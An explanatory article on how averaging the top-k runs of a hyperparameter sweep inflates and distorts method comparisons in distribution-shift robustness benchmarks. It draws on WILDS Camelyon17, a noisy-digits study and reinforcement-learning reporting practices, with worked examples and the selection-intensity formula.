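# Averaging the top-k runs of a hyperparameter sweep in robustness benchmarks: selection bias, variance and fair comparison

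## What is compared when training methods are tested under distribution shift?

Averaging the top-k runs of a hyperparameter sweep is one way to give a training method a single score. A researcher trains many models with the method, varying its settings and random starting point, then ranks them and reports the mean accuracy of the best k (say, three of twenty), usually with a standard deviation. The practice appears in robustness benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well models cope with data unlike their training data. Margins on these benchmarks are small. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) that no specialised method in their comparison beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. The choice of how to summarise runs can therefore decide which method looks best if it moves a score by two or three points.

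### Five hospitals

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, pathologists look for spreading breast cancer in stained slices of lymph node, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan those slices. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts of this kind, includes Camelyon17, which is built from the slides of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to predict whether the centre of a small square of tissue, 96 pixels on a side, contains any tumour. Three hospitals supply about 302,000 squares for training. The test squares come from another hospital, which the researchers picked because its slides looked the most different.

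Half the squares contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Models with ordinary training averaged 93.2% on new squares from the three training hospitals and 70.3% on squares from the fifth hospital. To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the drop came from the shift rather than from difficult slides.

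Data that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data that differ from them systematically are out-of-distribution (OOD). Each hospital here is a domain, a group of data with a common source or condition. Domains can also be artificial. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to images of handwritten digits in ten steps, trained models on the clean digits and those with the faintest noise, and tested them on the rest.

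Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all training domains and minimises the average error. The model can therefore rely on any feature that is predictive in the pooled data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, and it then fails on a cow at the beach.

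Methods meant to beat ERM typically use domain labels. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimises the loss on the domain with the highest loss instead of the average loss.

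None of the three alternatives to ERM helped at the fifth hospital. Koh and colleagues report 68.4% for Group DRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL, against 70.3% for ERM. But each figure is an average over ten training runs, with standard deviations between 6.4 and 8.1 points, so the 1.9-point gap between ERM and Group DRO looks rather small.

### Configurations, seeds and runs

A hyperparameter is a choice that the researcher fixes before training starts. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, is the usual example. IRM and CORAL each bring a further one, the penalty weight, which sets how much agreement between domains counts against plain accuracy. In the practical version of IRM a penalty weight of zero gives back ERM exactly, so "IRM" names a whole range of procedures with ERM at one end. (When Koh and colleagues tuned both methods on Camelyon17,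 the search settled on the lowest penalty weight on offer in each case.)

These choices can determine whether a method works. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that Group DRO fails on large networks under standard settings, because such networks fit every group in the training data perfectly, which leaves no worst group to improve. Much stronger regularization (a heavier penalty on large weights, or stopping early) raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 points. A comparison that never tried those settings would in effect have tested a different method under the name Group DRO.

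A configuration is one setting of all the hyperparameters. A seed is the number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A run trains one model with one configuration and one seed, and yields one test score. A sweep is all the runs made while searching over configurations for one method, and the tuning budget is the number of runs, or the amount of compute, that each method's sweep may use. For ERM on Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues tried every combination of three learning rates and three regularization strengths, nine configurations in all, and reported results over ten seeds.

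Researchers often select within a run too, by keeping the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) instead of the last. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) is a benchmark of 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and running from a phone's motion sensors. Its models were trained for 10,000 steps and evaluated every 100, so each run produced a hundred candidates before any comparison between runs.

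Researchers fit a model's weights on training data, choose among checkpoints and configurations using validation data that the model has not trained on, and ideally use test data only for the final measurement. Camelyon17 has two validation sets, one from the three training hospitals and one from a fourth hospital.

### Twelve scores for one method

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) treats a benchmark result as one draw of a random variable, which is the right way to view the results of a sweep. Suppose a researcher tries four configurations of one method with three seeds each. The table gives invented test accuracies, in percent, at a hospital not seen in training. The figures in brackets are accuracies on held-out data from the training hospitals and are not needed until later.

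| Configuration | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 (95.8) | 74 (94.9) | 68 (95.1) | 71.0 (95.3) |
| B | 63 (94.2) | 83 (94.6) | 64 (95.6) | 70.0 (94.8) |
| C | 76 (95.5) | 73 (95.3) | 79 (94.4) | 76.0 (95.1) |
| D | 60 (93.1) | 64 (93.9) | 53 (92.8) | 59.0 (93.3) |

The method's reported accuracy depends on how the twelve runs are summarized. Their mean is 69.0, and the best run scores 83. That run belongs to configuration B and looks like a lucky seed, since B's other two runs score 63 and 64. The best configuration is C, with a mean of 76.0. The top-3 average is 79.3, from the runs at 83, 79 and 76. Because these runs come from two configurations, their average is not the expected accuracy of any single configuration.

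All four numbers are calculated correctly from the same sweep, but they measure different things, and each depends on the sweep as well as the method. If the researcher had never tried D, the mean would be 72.3 instead of 69.0, although the method would be the same.

Real sweeps also vary across both configurations and seeds. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) measured the test accuracy of 64 configurations on each of eight image tasks. The best configuration beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the task. On two other datasets, Zaveri retrained configurations with five seeds each, and the typical standard deviation within a configuration was 2.3 points on one and 1.2 on the other. Seed variation was enough to change the winner in 11 of the 14 tasks where two selection rules picked different configurations.

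Sometimes the results from different seeds do not cluster around their average. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), the models started from fixed pretrained weights, so the seed controlled only the order and grouping of the training examples. For one of the two best models, three of five seeds did well on all three OOD test sets and the other two did substantially worse on all three, so an average over the five does not describe any of the trained models.

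This is generally called underspecification. The training data and the ordinary test don't determine which of many equally accurate models training produces, and the differences between those models show only on unusual data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language and health-record systems, where changing the seed left ordinary accuracy intact but altered the results of stress tests. The size of the effect varies. Leaving out two WILDS datasets that score a small subgroup, Koh and colleagues found a modest difference, with an average standard deviation of 2.6 points OOD against 2.0 ID. Camelyon17 is an extreme case. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) raises the question of what a significant difference between two models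 means if two seeds of the same model can also differ significantly.

### Three decisions behind every reported number

To reduce a table like this to one published figure, researchers must decide how many runs to make, which selection score to rank them by, and which summary to report.

Budget often limits the number of runs. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) describes 20 configurations with 3 seeds for every held-out domain, or 240 runs on a benchmark with four domains. *Moment Alignment* (2025) describes 5 configurations with 3 runs each, and gives time and resources as the reason. The number of runs affects some summaries far more than others. In the invented sweep, using all twelve runs instead of only those from seed 1 raises the mean from 67.5 to 69.0 and the top-3 average from 70.0 to 79.3, with no change to the method. How large this effect gets is a question of selection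 bias.

The selection score is the measurement a researcher uses to rank runs and decide which to keep. The top-3 average of 79.3 uses test accuracy as the selection score. Ranking by the figures in brackets instead keeps A's first run, B's third and C's first, whose test accuracies average 70.3, and places the run that scored 83 seventh.

There are more ways to summarize the runs than the four above. Napoli and Borin choose the configuration with the best validation accuracy averaged over seeds and report its mean test accuracy over three runs. On the invented table, with the bracketed figures as validation, this picks A and gives 71.0. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, choose the best configuration separately for each of five seeds and then average over the seeds. On the same table, this picks A for seed 1, C for seed 2 and B for seed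 3, and gives an average of 69.3. Li and colleagues average the top three of twenty runs. Because the data are invented, the sizes of these gaps prove nothing, but a reader who sees only "71.0" or "79.3" in a results table cannot tell which procedure produced it.

Of the three decisions, distribution shift makes only the choice of selection score hard. In ordinary machine learning, researchers set aside a random part of the data for validation. It resembles the test data, so a run that does well on one will probably do well on the other. Under shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data in this way. To rank the runs correctly, researchers would need labelled examples from the fifth hospital, which they are assumed not to have during training. If they did have them, it would make sense to train on them, since a single slide added nearly twelve points.

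So researchers use substitutes. Training-domain validation ranks runs by accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, like the bracketed figures. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each configuration without one of the training domains and scores it on that domain, to simulate the real shift. Oracle selection ranks runs using labelled data from the test domain, and so no longer treats that domain as unseen.

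Selecting models without test-domain data misses good models in the sweep. Koh and colleagues write that on Camelyon17, some combinations of hyperparameters and seed do well at both the training hospitals and the new one, but the training and validation data give no reliable way to find them. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) plots every trained model in a sweep on coloured digits. Many models from the proposed method exceeded 90% accuracy, but validation on a held-out training domain missed some of the strong ones. For Napoli and Borin's most elaborate combinations of methods, choosing checkpoints by training-domain validation recovered 53% of the improvement available to an oracle when the dataset changed, and 26% when the phone moved to another part of the body.

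Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark because it needs access to the test domain. *Moment Alignment* defends it as the more realistic option, arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on at least a little data from where it will be used. That seems true of many hospitals, but a score from oracle selection is evidence only about hospitals that can label some of their own slides.

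## How is a top-k average computed, and who has reported one?

Computing a top-k average takes five steps.

1. Choose the hyperparameters to search over and the number of runs, n.
2. Draw a configuration and a seed for each run, and train all n models.
3. Compute the selection score of every run.
4. Sort the runs by selection score and keep the k highest.
5. Report the mean test score of those k runs, usually with their standard deviation.

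If t₁ is the test score of the run with the highest selection score, t₂ the test score of the run ranked next, and so on, the top-k average is

$$T_k = \frac{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_k}{k}.$$

Setting k = n gives the plain mean of the sweep, and k = 1 gives the top-ranked run alone. For a fixed k, the average becomes more selective as the number of runs grows, even though that number does not appear in the formula. The top 3 of 20 runs are the best 15%, while the top 3 of 500 are the best 0.6%.

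The recipe does not specify what the selection score measures or which runs are ranked against each other. Researchers have made both choices in several ways, sometimes within a single paper.

### Six runs, ranked four ways

Suppose a researcher trains six models with one method and tests each on held-out data from the training domains, on mildly shifted data and on strongly shifted data. The accuracies below, in percent, are invented.

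| Run | Training domains | Mild shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 88 | 40 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 76 | 58 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 84 | 44 |
| 4 | 99.0 | 72 | 62 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 80 | 30 |
| 6 | 98.7 | 68 | 48 |

With k = 2, the choice of selection score gives the following averages.

| Selection score | Runs kept | Mild shift | Strong shift | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild-shift accuracy | 1, 3 | 86 | 42 | 44 |
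| Strong-shift accuracy | 2, 4 | 74 | 60 | 14 |
| Training-domain validation | 2, 5 | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| None (all runs) | 1–6 | 78 | 47 | 31 |

The average run loses 31 points between the two shifts, but a reader could conclude that the method loses 44 or only 14, depending on which data the researcher used to rank the runs.

The fourth ranking uses worst-domain accuracy, which is a run's lowest accuracy on any test domain. Here every run does worst under the strong shift, so this ranking again keeps runs 2 and 4. It would keep different runs if the models had different worst domains. This ranking is meant to favour models that have no weak domain, but the researcher needs labelled data from every test domain to compute it.

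A researcher can also rank the runs separately in each domain, which gives 86 under the mild shift and 60 under the strong one. Both are correct top-2 averages, but they come from different pairs of runs, and no single pair in the sweep reaches both. A plot that joins such points into one curve makes the method look more robust than anything the researcher trained.

A top-k average also depends on which runs are in the pool. If the six runs share one configuration and differ only in seed, the top two are the luckiest seeds. If each run has its own configuration and a single seed, the ranking mixes good settings with good luck, and the six scores alone can't separate the two. Ranking configurations by their averages over several seeds, as Napoli and Borin do, reduces the effect of luck. The pool can also include runs from different methods, so that the top k are the best models found by any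 method.

### Three of twenty on noisy digits

Li and colleagues used top-3 averages to study how well a model's accuracy under one degree of shift predicts its accuracy when the same kind of shift gets slightly worse. This matters in practice because labelled data from severe conditions are usually rare, so a practitioner may have to judge a model on data from milder ones.

They label the noise levels of their digits from D0 (clean) to D10. Each step raises the standard deviation of the pixel noise by 0.08, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so D4, D5 and D6 have noise levels of 0.32, 0.40 and 0.48. The training domains, D0 and D1, have 30,000 images each, a fifth of which were used for validation. Each test domain has 10,000 images, all made from the same originals.

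They trained ERM and 27 other algorithms on a four-layer convolutional network (CNN), using a random search of 20 runs per method. They also ran experiments with ResNet-50, a much larger standard network. Neither network was pretrained. For ERM and eight representative methods, they then ranked each method's 20 runs by accuracy at D4, kept the top 3, and reported how those same three models did at D4, D5 and D6.

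VREx penalises differences in loss between the training domains. Spectral decoupling penalises large network outputs, RSC suppresses the features the model relies on most, and Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains. CAD tries to remove information about the domain from the features. IB-IRM is IRM with an added limit on how much information the features carry.

| Method | CNN, D4 | CNN, D5 | CNN, D6 | ResNet-50, D4 | ResNet-50, D5 | ResNet-50, D6 |
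|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8±2.8 | 47.7±5.2 | 26.5±5.0 | 97.4±0.3 | 84.0±5.5 | 54.8±14.6 |
| VREx | 90.1±1.7 | 74.3±5.6 | 53.4±6.4 | 64.6±1.7 | 32.1±2.3 | 17.4±0.9 |
| IRM | 78.7±2.4 | 57.6±8.2 | 38.0±11.3 | 95.7±0.8 | 82.4±1.3 | 56.6±6.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7±1.2 | 57.7±2.3 | 35.7±2.1 | 97.8±0.4 | 92.4±2.1 | 76.5±6.0 |
| Group DRO | 74.0±1.7 | 50.3±5.7 | 29.9±8.4 | 82.4±9.0 | 53.1±17.7 | 30.5±10.4 |
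| RSC | 84.3±4.6 | 61.4±7.2 | 39.6±7.1 | 88.4±4.0 | 64.6±8.6 | 39.2±8.0 |
| Mixup | 93.2±0.4 | 84.1±2.3 | 69.2±1.9 | 85.4±3.7 | 49.2±16.2 | 26.6±13.2 |
| CAD | 94.1±1.0 | 78.7±3.1 | 58.6±4.0 | 78.8±19.6 | 50.6±22.0 | 30.5±13.1 |
| IB-IRM | 86.1±5.6 | 68.9±9.7 | 54.6±13.3 | 91.0±2.9 | 59.5±12.0 | 30.1±12.3 |

Every method loses accuracy from D4 to D5, often a great deal. With the CNN, ERM falls from 77.8% to 47.7% after one more step of noise and to 26.5% after two; guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. Li and colleagues report these losses as percentages of the D4 score. Their largest single-step loss is 50.3%, for VREx with ResNet-50, which falls from 64.6% to 32.1%, or 32.5 percentage points. In points, the largest single-step loss is Mixup's 36.2 and the smallest is spectral decoupling's 5.4, both with ResNet-50.

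The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the network. At D4, ERM ranks eighth of nine with the CNN but second with ResNet-50, while VREx drops from third to last and CAD from first to eighth. Some rankings also change with the noise level. With the CNN, CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at D4 but more than five points behind it at D5.

Even the top few runs of a sweep can include a poor one. CAD's top three runs with ResNet-50 average 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 19.6. Two runs at 90% and one at 56% would give almost exactly these figures, so the third-best of 20 runs may have been poor.

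### Six kinds of summary in one study

The table of nine methods is only one of the ways in which Li and colleagues summarize their runs.

| Result | Pool | Selection score | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine methods at D4, D5 and D6 | 20 runs per method | Accuracy at D4 | Mean of top 3 |
| Best models for each noise level | All methods together | Accuracy at that level | Mean of top 3 |
| Methods compared over all noise levels | Each method separately | Worst-domain accuracy | Mean of top 3 |
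| Methods compared on rotated digits | Each method separately | Training-domain validation | Mean of top 3 |
| ERM trained on different degrees of shift | 20 ERM runs | None | Mean of all 20 |
| Pretrained models against models trained from scratch | 3 seeds | None between runs | Mean of all 3 |

The first four rows are all averages of three models, but they are not comparable. In the second row, the top 3 are chosen from the pooled runs of every method. If each of the 28 methods contributed 20 runs, the top 3 are about the best half a percent of 560 runs, whereas the top 3 of one method's 20 runs are the best 15%. The plot has a separate curve for each ranking domain, and each curve follows the same three models across all noise levels, which avoids the misleading curve described above. The plot shows that the models that do best at D4 are often much worse than others at higher noise.

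Worst-domain ranking is less informative on this dataset because many models fail completely on the noisiest images. For example, the ERM runs that did best on clean digits average 10.1% at D10, which is no better than guessing. When most of a method's runs score that low, their order depends on differences of about a point between failed models. The ranking means more for a method like Mixup, whose runs chosen on clean digits still reach 21.4%.

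For the rotated digits, Li and colleagues ranked runs by training-domain validation, so the test domains did not affect the selection. This makes the averages easier to interpret as the performance a practitioner would get without labels from the shifted domains. The models were trained on upright digits and digits rotated by 80 degrees, and the specialised methods helped only to a limited extent at the rotations in between.

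Li and colleagues also took the best ERM run and the best CAD run by worst-domain accuracy and highlighted the parts of an image each model relied on. The ERM model used small local features, which noise easily destroys, while the CAD model relied more on the overall shape of the digit. This is a plausible explanation of the difference in robustness, but it is based on only the top run of each method (k = 1), and another ERM run might have learned different features.

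### Analysis: what differs between ERM's twenty runs?

Li and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.001 and the batch size (the number of images per training step) at 64. They used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). For all other hyperparameters, they followed the search in DomainBed, the software behind Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison.

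That leaves ERM with little or nothing to search over, because it has no penalty weight or other setting of its own. They also mention only different initial weights and different orders of the training data when describing the 20 ERM models they averaged without selection. So ERM's 20 runs in the main table were probably one configuration with 20 seeds, while VREx's 20 runs would have varied the penalty weight as well.

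If so, the searches were unequal even though the numbers of runs were equal. Both top-3 averages reflect lucky seeds, but VREx's also reflects well-chosen settings. Selection also raises the average more for a method whose runs vary more. For example, if 20 runs of one method are spread evenly between 60% and 80%, and 20 runs of another between 50% and 90%, both methods average 70%, but their top-3 averages are 78.9% and 87.9%.

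This doesn't show that VREx's lead over ERM is an artefact. Li and colleagues also report how models chosen on D0 or D1 did at every noise level, which helps to test the lead. With the CNN, VREx leads ERM at D4 by 12.3 points when models are ranked on D4, by 11.5 when they are ranked on D0, and by 0.2 when they are ranked on D1. At D5 the same three leads are 26.6, 10.1 and −1.1. Averages over a few runs that differ by ten points or more are bound to vary, but a lead that disappears when models are ranked on faintly noisy digits instead of clean ones is a weak reason to prefer VREx. Mixup's lead over ERM looks much more reliable, at 15.4, 32.7 and 29.9 points at D4 under the same three rankings.

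The fixed settings also limit what the comparison covers. A learning rate of 0.001 may suit some methods better than others, and none of ERM's other settings were varied to compensate for a poor fit.

### Analysis: how much of the drop comes from ranking at D4?

Runs picked for an extreme score on one measurement are usually less extreme on another, which statisticians call regression to the mean. It could exaggerate the drop from D4 to D5, because Li and colleagues chose the three models for being good at D4. If "lead" means the selected runs' advantage over the average run, then

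drop of the selected runs = average drop + lead at D4 − lead at D5.

In the invented sweep, the runs chosen on the mild shift lead by 8 points under that shift but trail by 5 under the strong one. This increases the average drop between the two shifts from 31 points to 44.

Luck with the particular test images can explain little of this in the real experiment. On 10,000 images, an accuracy of 78% has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so a model that scored 78% at D4 would score nearly the same on new images with the same level of image noise. The selected models really are better at D4, so the important question is whether their advantage carries over to D5.

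Runs chosen on clean digits offer a rough baseline, because their scores are so close that choosing among them is probably close to picking runs at random. The ERM runs chosen this way average 99.37% on D0 with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, about as small as the sampling error. The table compares the two selections for four methods, all with the CNN.

| Method | Ranked on D0: D4 to D5 | Drop | Ranked on D4: D4 to D5 | Drop |
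|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4 to 22.0 | 26.4 | 77.8 to 47.7 | 30.1 |
| VREx | 59.8 to 32.0 | 27.8 | 90.1 to 74.3 | 15.8 |
| Mixup | 81.1 to 64.7 | 16.4 | 93.2 to 84.1 | 9.1 |
| CAD | 77.7 to 48.1 | 29.6 | 94.1 to 78.7 | 15.4 |

For ERM, selection at D4 makes the drop 3.7 points larger. This small effect is uncertain, because ERM runs ranked on D1 and D2 lose 27.5 and 31.2 points. Selection at D4 makes the drop smaller for the other three methods and for the remaining five methods in the main table. Their leads grow between D4 and D5.

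This is probably because of how accuracy declines. It stays near 99% at low noise, falls steeply over a few steps, and levels off around 10%. A run that is unusually good at D4 tends to start its steep fall later, so it may still be near the top of the slope when a typical run is halfway down. Regression to the mean still occurs, but this effect outweighs it here.

The results are mixed over two steps, from D4 to D6. ERM loses 51.3 points when the runs are ranked on D4 and 35.5 when they are ranked on D0, though the runs ranked on D0 had almost no accuracy left to lose by D6. CAD loses 35.5 points under the D4 ranking and 51.3 under the D0 ranking.

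The main finding still holds, because selection at D4 does not explain why a small increase in noise can ruin a model that was performing well. But selection does raise the D4 scores. ERM's 77.8% is nearly 30 points above the runs chosen on clean digits, and if all of ERM's runs share one configuration, that gap comes from differences between seeds. A single ERM run with the published settings would probably score well below 77.8%.

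The averages over all 20 ERM models involve no ranking, so selection bias cannot affect them. Li and colleagues used them to ask the reverse question, whether training on strongly shifted data protects a model against milder shifts. It generally did on noisy digits but not always on rotated digits, where models trained on clean digits plus the most strongly rotated ones could do worse at the mildest rotations than models trained on clean digits alone.

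The ranking at D4 also suits the study's purpose of describing how models behave as a shift grows. It matches the situation of a practitioner who has labelled data at one noise level and needs a model for worse conditions. D5 and D6 were not used in the selection, so the scores there are fair estimates of what such a practitioner would get. Li and colleagues compare methods mainly to show that the comparison changes with the degree of shift, not to build a leaderboard. Most of the difficulties above arise when a reader uses the D4 columns as a leaderboard.

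### Five of fifty in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward such as a game score, were reporting averages of their best runs some years earlier. For *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Mnih, Badia and colleagues trained four algorithms on five Atari games, with 50 different learning rates and random initialisations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) lists that work as reporting its top five trials. The average therefore covers the best tenth (k = 5, n = 50) of a pool that varied both a hyperparameter and the seed.

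Besides averaging the top five runs, Mnih and colleagues examined the scores across the whole range of learning rates. They found that each algorithm and game usually had a range of learning rates that worked well, with almost no scores of zero inside it. They took this as evidence that the algorithms were stable. Readers can judge the chance of reproducing a good score much better from this check than from the average of the best five.

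Henderson and colleagues called it "not uncommon" to select the top N trials, but only two of the seven works whose trial counts they list did so. These were the Atari study and a 2017 paper by Wu and colleagues that reported its top two or top three. The other five give plain counts of between three and nine runs. This shows that prominent papers had used the practice, but it is not enough to estimate how widespread it was.

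They also found a related habit of reporting the highest average reward reached at any point in training. In their own tests of TRPO, a standard algorithm, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the average return was 2,021 and the maximum was 3,229, about 60% higher. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the figures were 3,576 and 5,197. Like choosing the best checkpoint, taking the maximum selects among moments within a run, and it can inflate a score before anyone compares runs.

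Henderson and colleagues showed that random seeds can produce large differences between averages even without selecting runs. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with a single configuration, randomly split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), and the difference could be mistaken for one between two algorithms.

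The p-value deserves some caution because the test drew on the whole course of training, and successive scores from one run are not independent. A single split also shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often. Still, Henderson and colleagues had good reason to call top-N reporting potentially misleading. A random split uses whichever groups come up, whereas a top-5 average always uses the most favourable of the 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten. Henderson and colleagues recommended averaging over different seeds unless choosing a seed is explicitly part of the algorithm.

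## How far does a top-k average sit above a typical run?

A simple formula gives the expected gap between a top-k average and a typical run, provided the scores in a sweep are independent and follow a normal distribution. Let m be the mean score of the runs a sweep could produce and s their standard deviation. If a researcher ranks n runs by test score and averages the best k, the expected result is

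$$E[T_k] = m + s \cdot i.$$

The selection intensity i is the expected number of standard deviations by which the average of the best k of n normal scores exceeds the mean. It depends only on k and n. For the top 3 of 20 it is 1.47, so a method whose runs average 70% with a standard deviation of 4 points has an expected top-3 average of 75.9%.

### Where the selection intensity comes from

Every normal score can take the form m + s·z, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Ranking the scores is then the same as ranking the z values. Write e₁ for the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws, e₂ for that of the next largest, and so on. Statisticians call these expected order statistics. The run ranked j has an expected score of m + s·eⱼ, and averaging over the top k gives

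$$i = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k}{k}.$$

Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact value as an integral. With ranks counted from the top, it is

$$e_j = \frac{n!}{(j-1)!\,(n-j)!}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,[1-\Phi(x)]^{\,j-1}\,\Phi(x)^{\,n-j}\,\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The integrand describes one draw landing at x, with j − 1 draws above it and n − j below, and the factor in front counts the ways to assign the draws to those places.

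Nobody needs to solve the integral by hand. Teichroew (1956), in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, covered samples of up to 20. For larger sweeps, R Documentation's *evNormOrdStats* describes an approximation by Blom that is accurate to about the second decimal place from n = 9 upwards:

$$e_j \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-j+5/8}{n+1/4}\right).$$

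For 20 runs, the three largest values are 1.87, 1.41 and 1.13, which average 1.47. The table gives i for other sweeps. The last two rows use Blom's approximation.

| Runs in the sweep | Best run | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.47 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

At n = 20, averaging the top three runs instead of reporting the best one lowers the excess from 1.87 to 1.47 standard deviations, a reduction of only about a fifth. Enlarging the sweep from 20 runs to 50 while still averaging the top three cancels this reduction. The average of the top 5 of 50 runs, as in the Atari study by Mnih and colleagues, would lie about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean if the scores were normal.

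Animal and plant breeders routinely use the same arithmetic, and the term "selection intensity" comes from their field. According to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, the top 5% of a very large population average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 25% average 1.27. Taking the best one or the best five of 20 runs selects the same fractions but gives slightly lower values, because a small sample often contains no extreme run.

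Machine learning researchers have mostly used the k = 1 case. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) estimates the expected best validation score for each number of runs, using the fact that random search produces independent scores from a single distribution. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) notes that this is the expected largest order statistic, which is m + s·e₁ for normal scores.

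### Two methods with the same mean

Suppose two methods both average 70% over their sweeps, but the standard deviation is 2 points for one and 6 for the other. With the top 3 of 20, they report about 72.9% and 78.8%. The more variable method appears to lead by 5.9 points, even though a randomly chosen run does equally well under either. In general, a more variable method B overtakes a method A with a higher mean whenever

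$$m_A - m_B < i\,(s_B - s_A).$$

With these spreads, A would need a mean almost six points higher just to draw level.

Spreads this large occur in practice. Changing only the seed gave Koh and colleagues' methods standard deviations of 6.4 to 8.1 points at the fifth hospital. If the scores were normal, averaging the top 3 of each method's ten runs would add 6.8 points for the method with the smallest spread and 8.6 for the one with the largest. That 1.8-point difference, due entirely to seeds, would be nearly as large as ERM's lead over Group DRO in the plain means.

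The 5.9-point gap in the invented example is meaningful if the spread comes from configurations and a user can find the good ones. The variable method is then the better choice for anyone prepared to tune it, and its plain mean is too low an estimate because it includes settings that nobody would use. But if the spread comes from seeds, the next person to train either method should expect 70%. If configurations matter but finding the good ones requires labels from the test domain, most users can't select the configurations that average 78.8%.

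A method's sensitivity to its settings is worth measuring separately. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 algorithms and measured this sensitivity for 14 of them by plotting performance against hyperparameters. They tried three learning rates on some datasets and five on others, but kept IRM's penalty weight on one fixed schedule, so their grid leaves out much of what distinguishes IRM from ERM. They also found that most specialised methods helped less in their common setup than in the experiments that introduced them. This could be because those earlier experiments tuned the methods generously or because they used different datasets.

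Sensitivity also depends on model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with randomly chosen settings and measured what share came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text). The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. They measured loss on ordinary validation data, not accuracy under shift, but if the pattern carries over, a top-k comparison would favor sensitive methods more on small networks than on larger ones.

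### How much of the excess would survive retraining?

To separate good settings from good luck, write the score of a run as

$$t = m + c + e,$$

where c is the effect of its configuration and e the effect of its seed. If the two are independent, with standard deviations σ_c and σ_e, then s² = σ_c² + σ_e². Retraining a configuration with a new seed keeps c and replaces e with a fresh draw that averages zero.

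A run that scores well probably has both a good configuration and a lucky seed. For normal scores, the expected share of the configuration in any deviation from the mean equals its share of the variance, σ_c²/s². The expected excess of a top-k average therefore splits into two terms:

$$s\,i \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{s}\,i}_{\text{survives retraining}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{s}\,i}_{\text{luck}}.$$

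If the standard deviation is 3 points across configurations and 2 across seeds, s is √13, or about 3.6. The top 3 of 20 runs then average 5.3 points above the mean. About 3.7 of those points would remain if those configurations were retrained with new seeds, and the other 1.6 come from lucky seeds.

Breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Their equation is R = h²S, where S is the parents' advantage over the population, h² is heritability and R is the offspring's advantage. In a sweep, differences between configurations correspond to heritable differences, and σ_c²/s² corresponds to h². *Short-term Changes in the Mean* explains that the offspring of exceptional parents are usually less exceptional because an animal's appearance is an imperfect guide to what it passes on.

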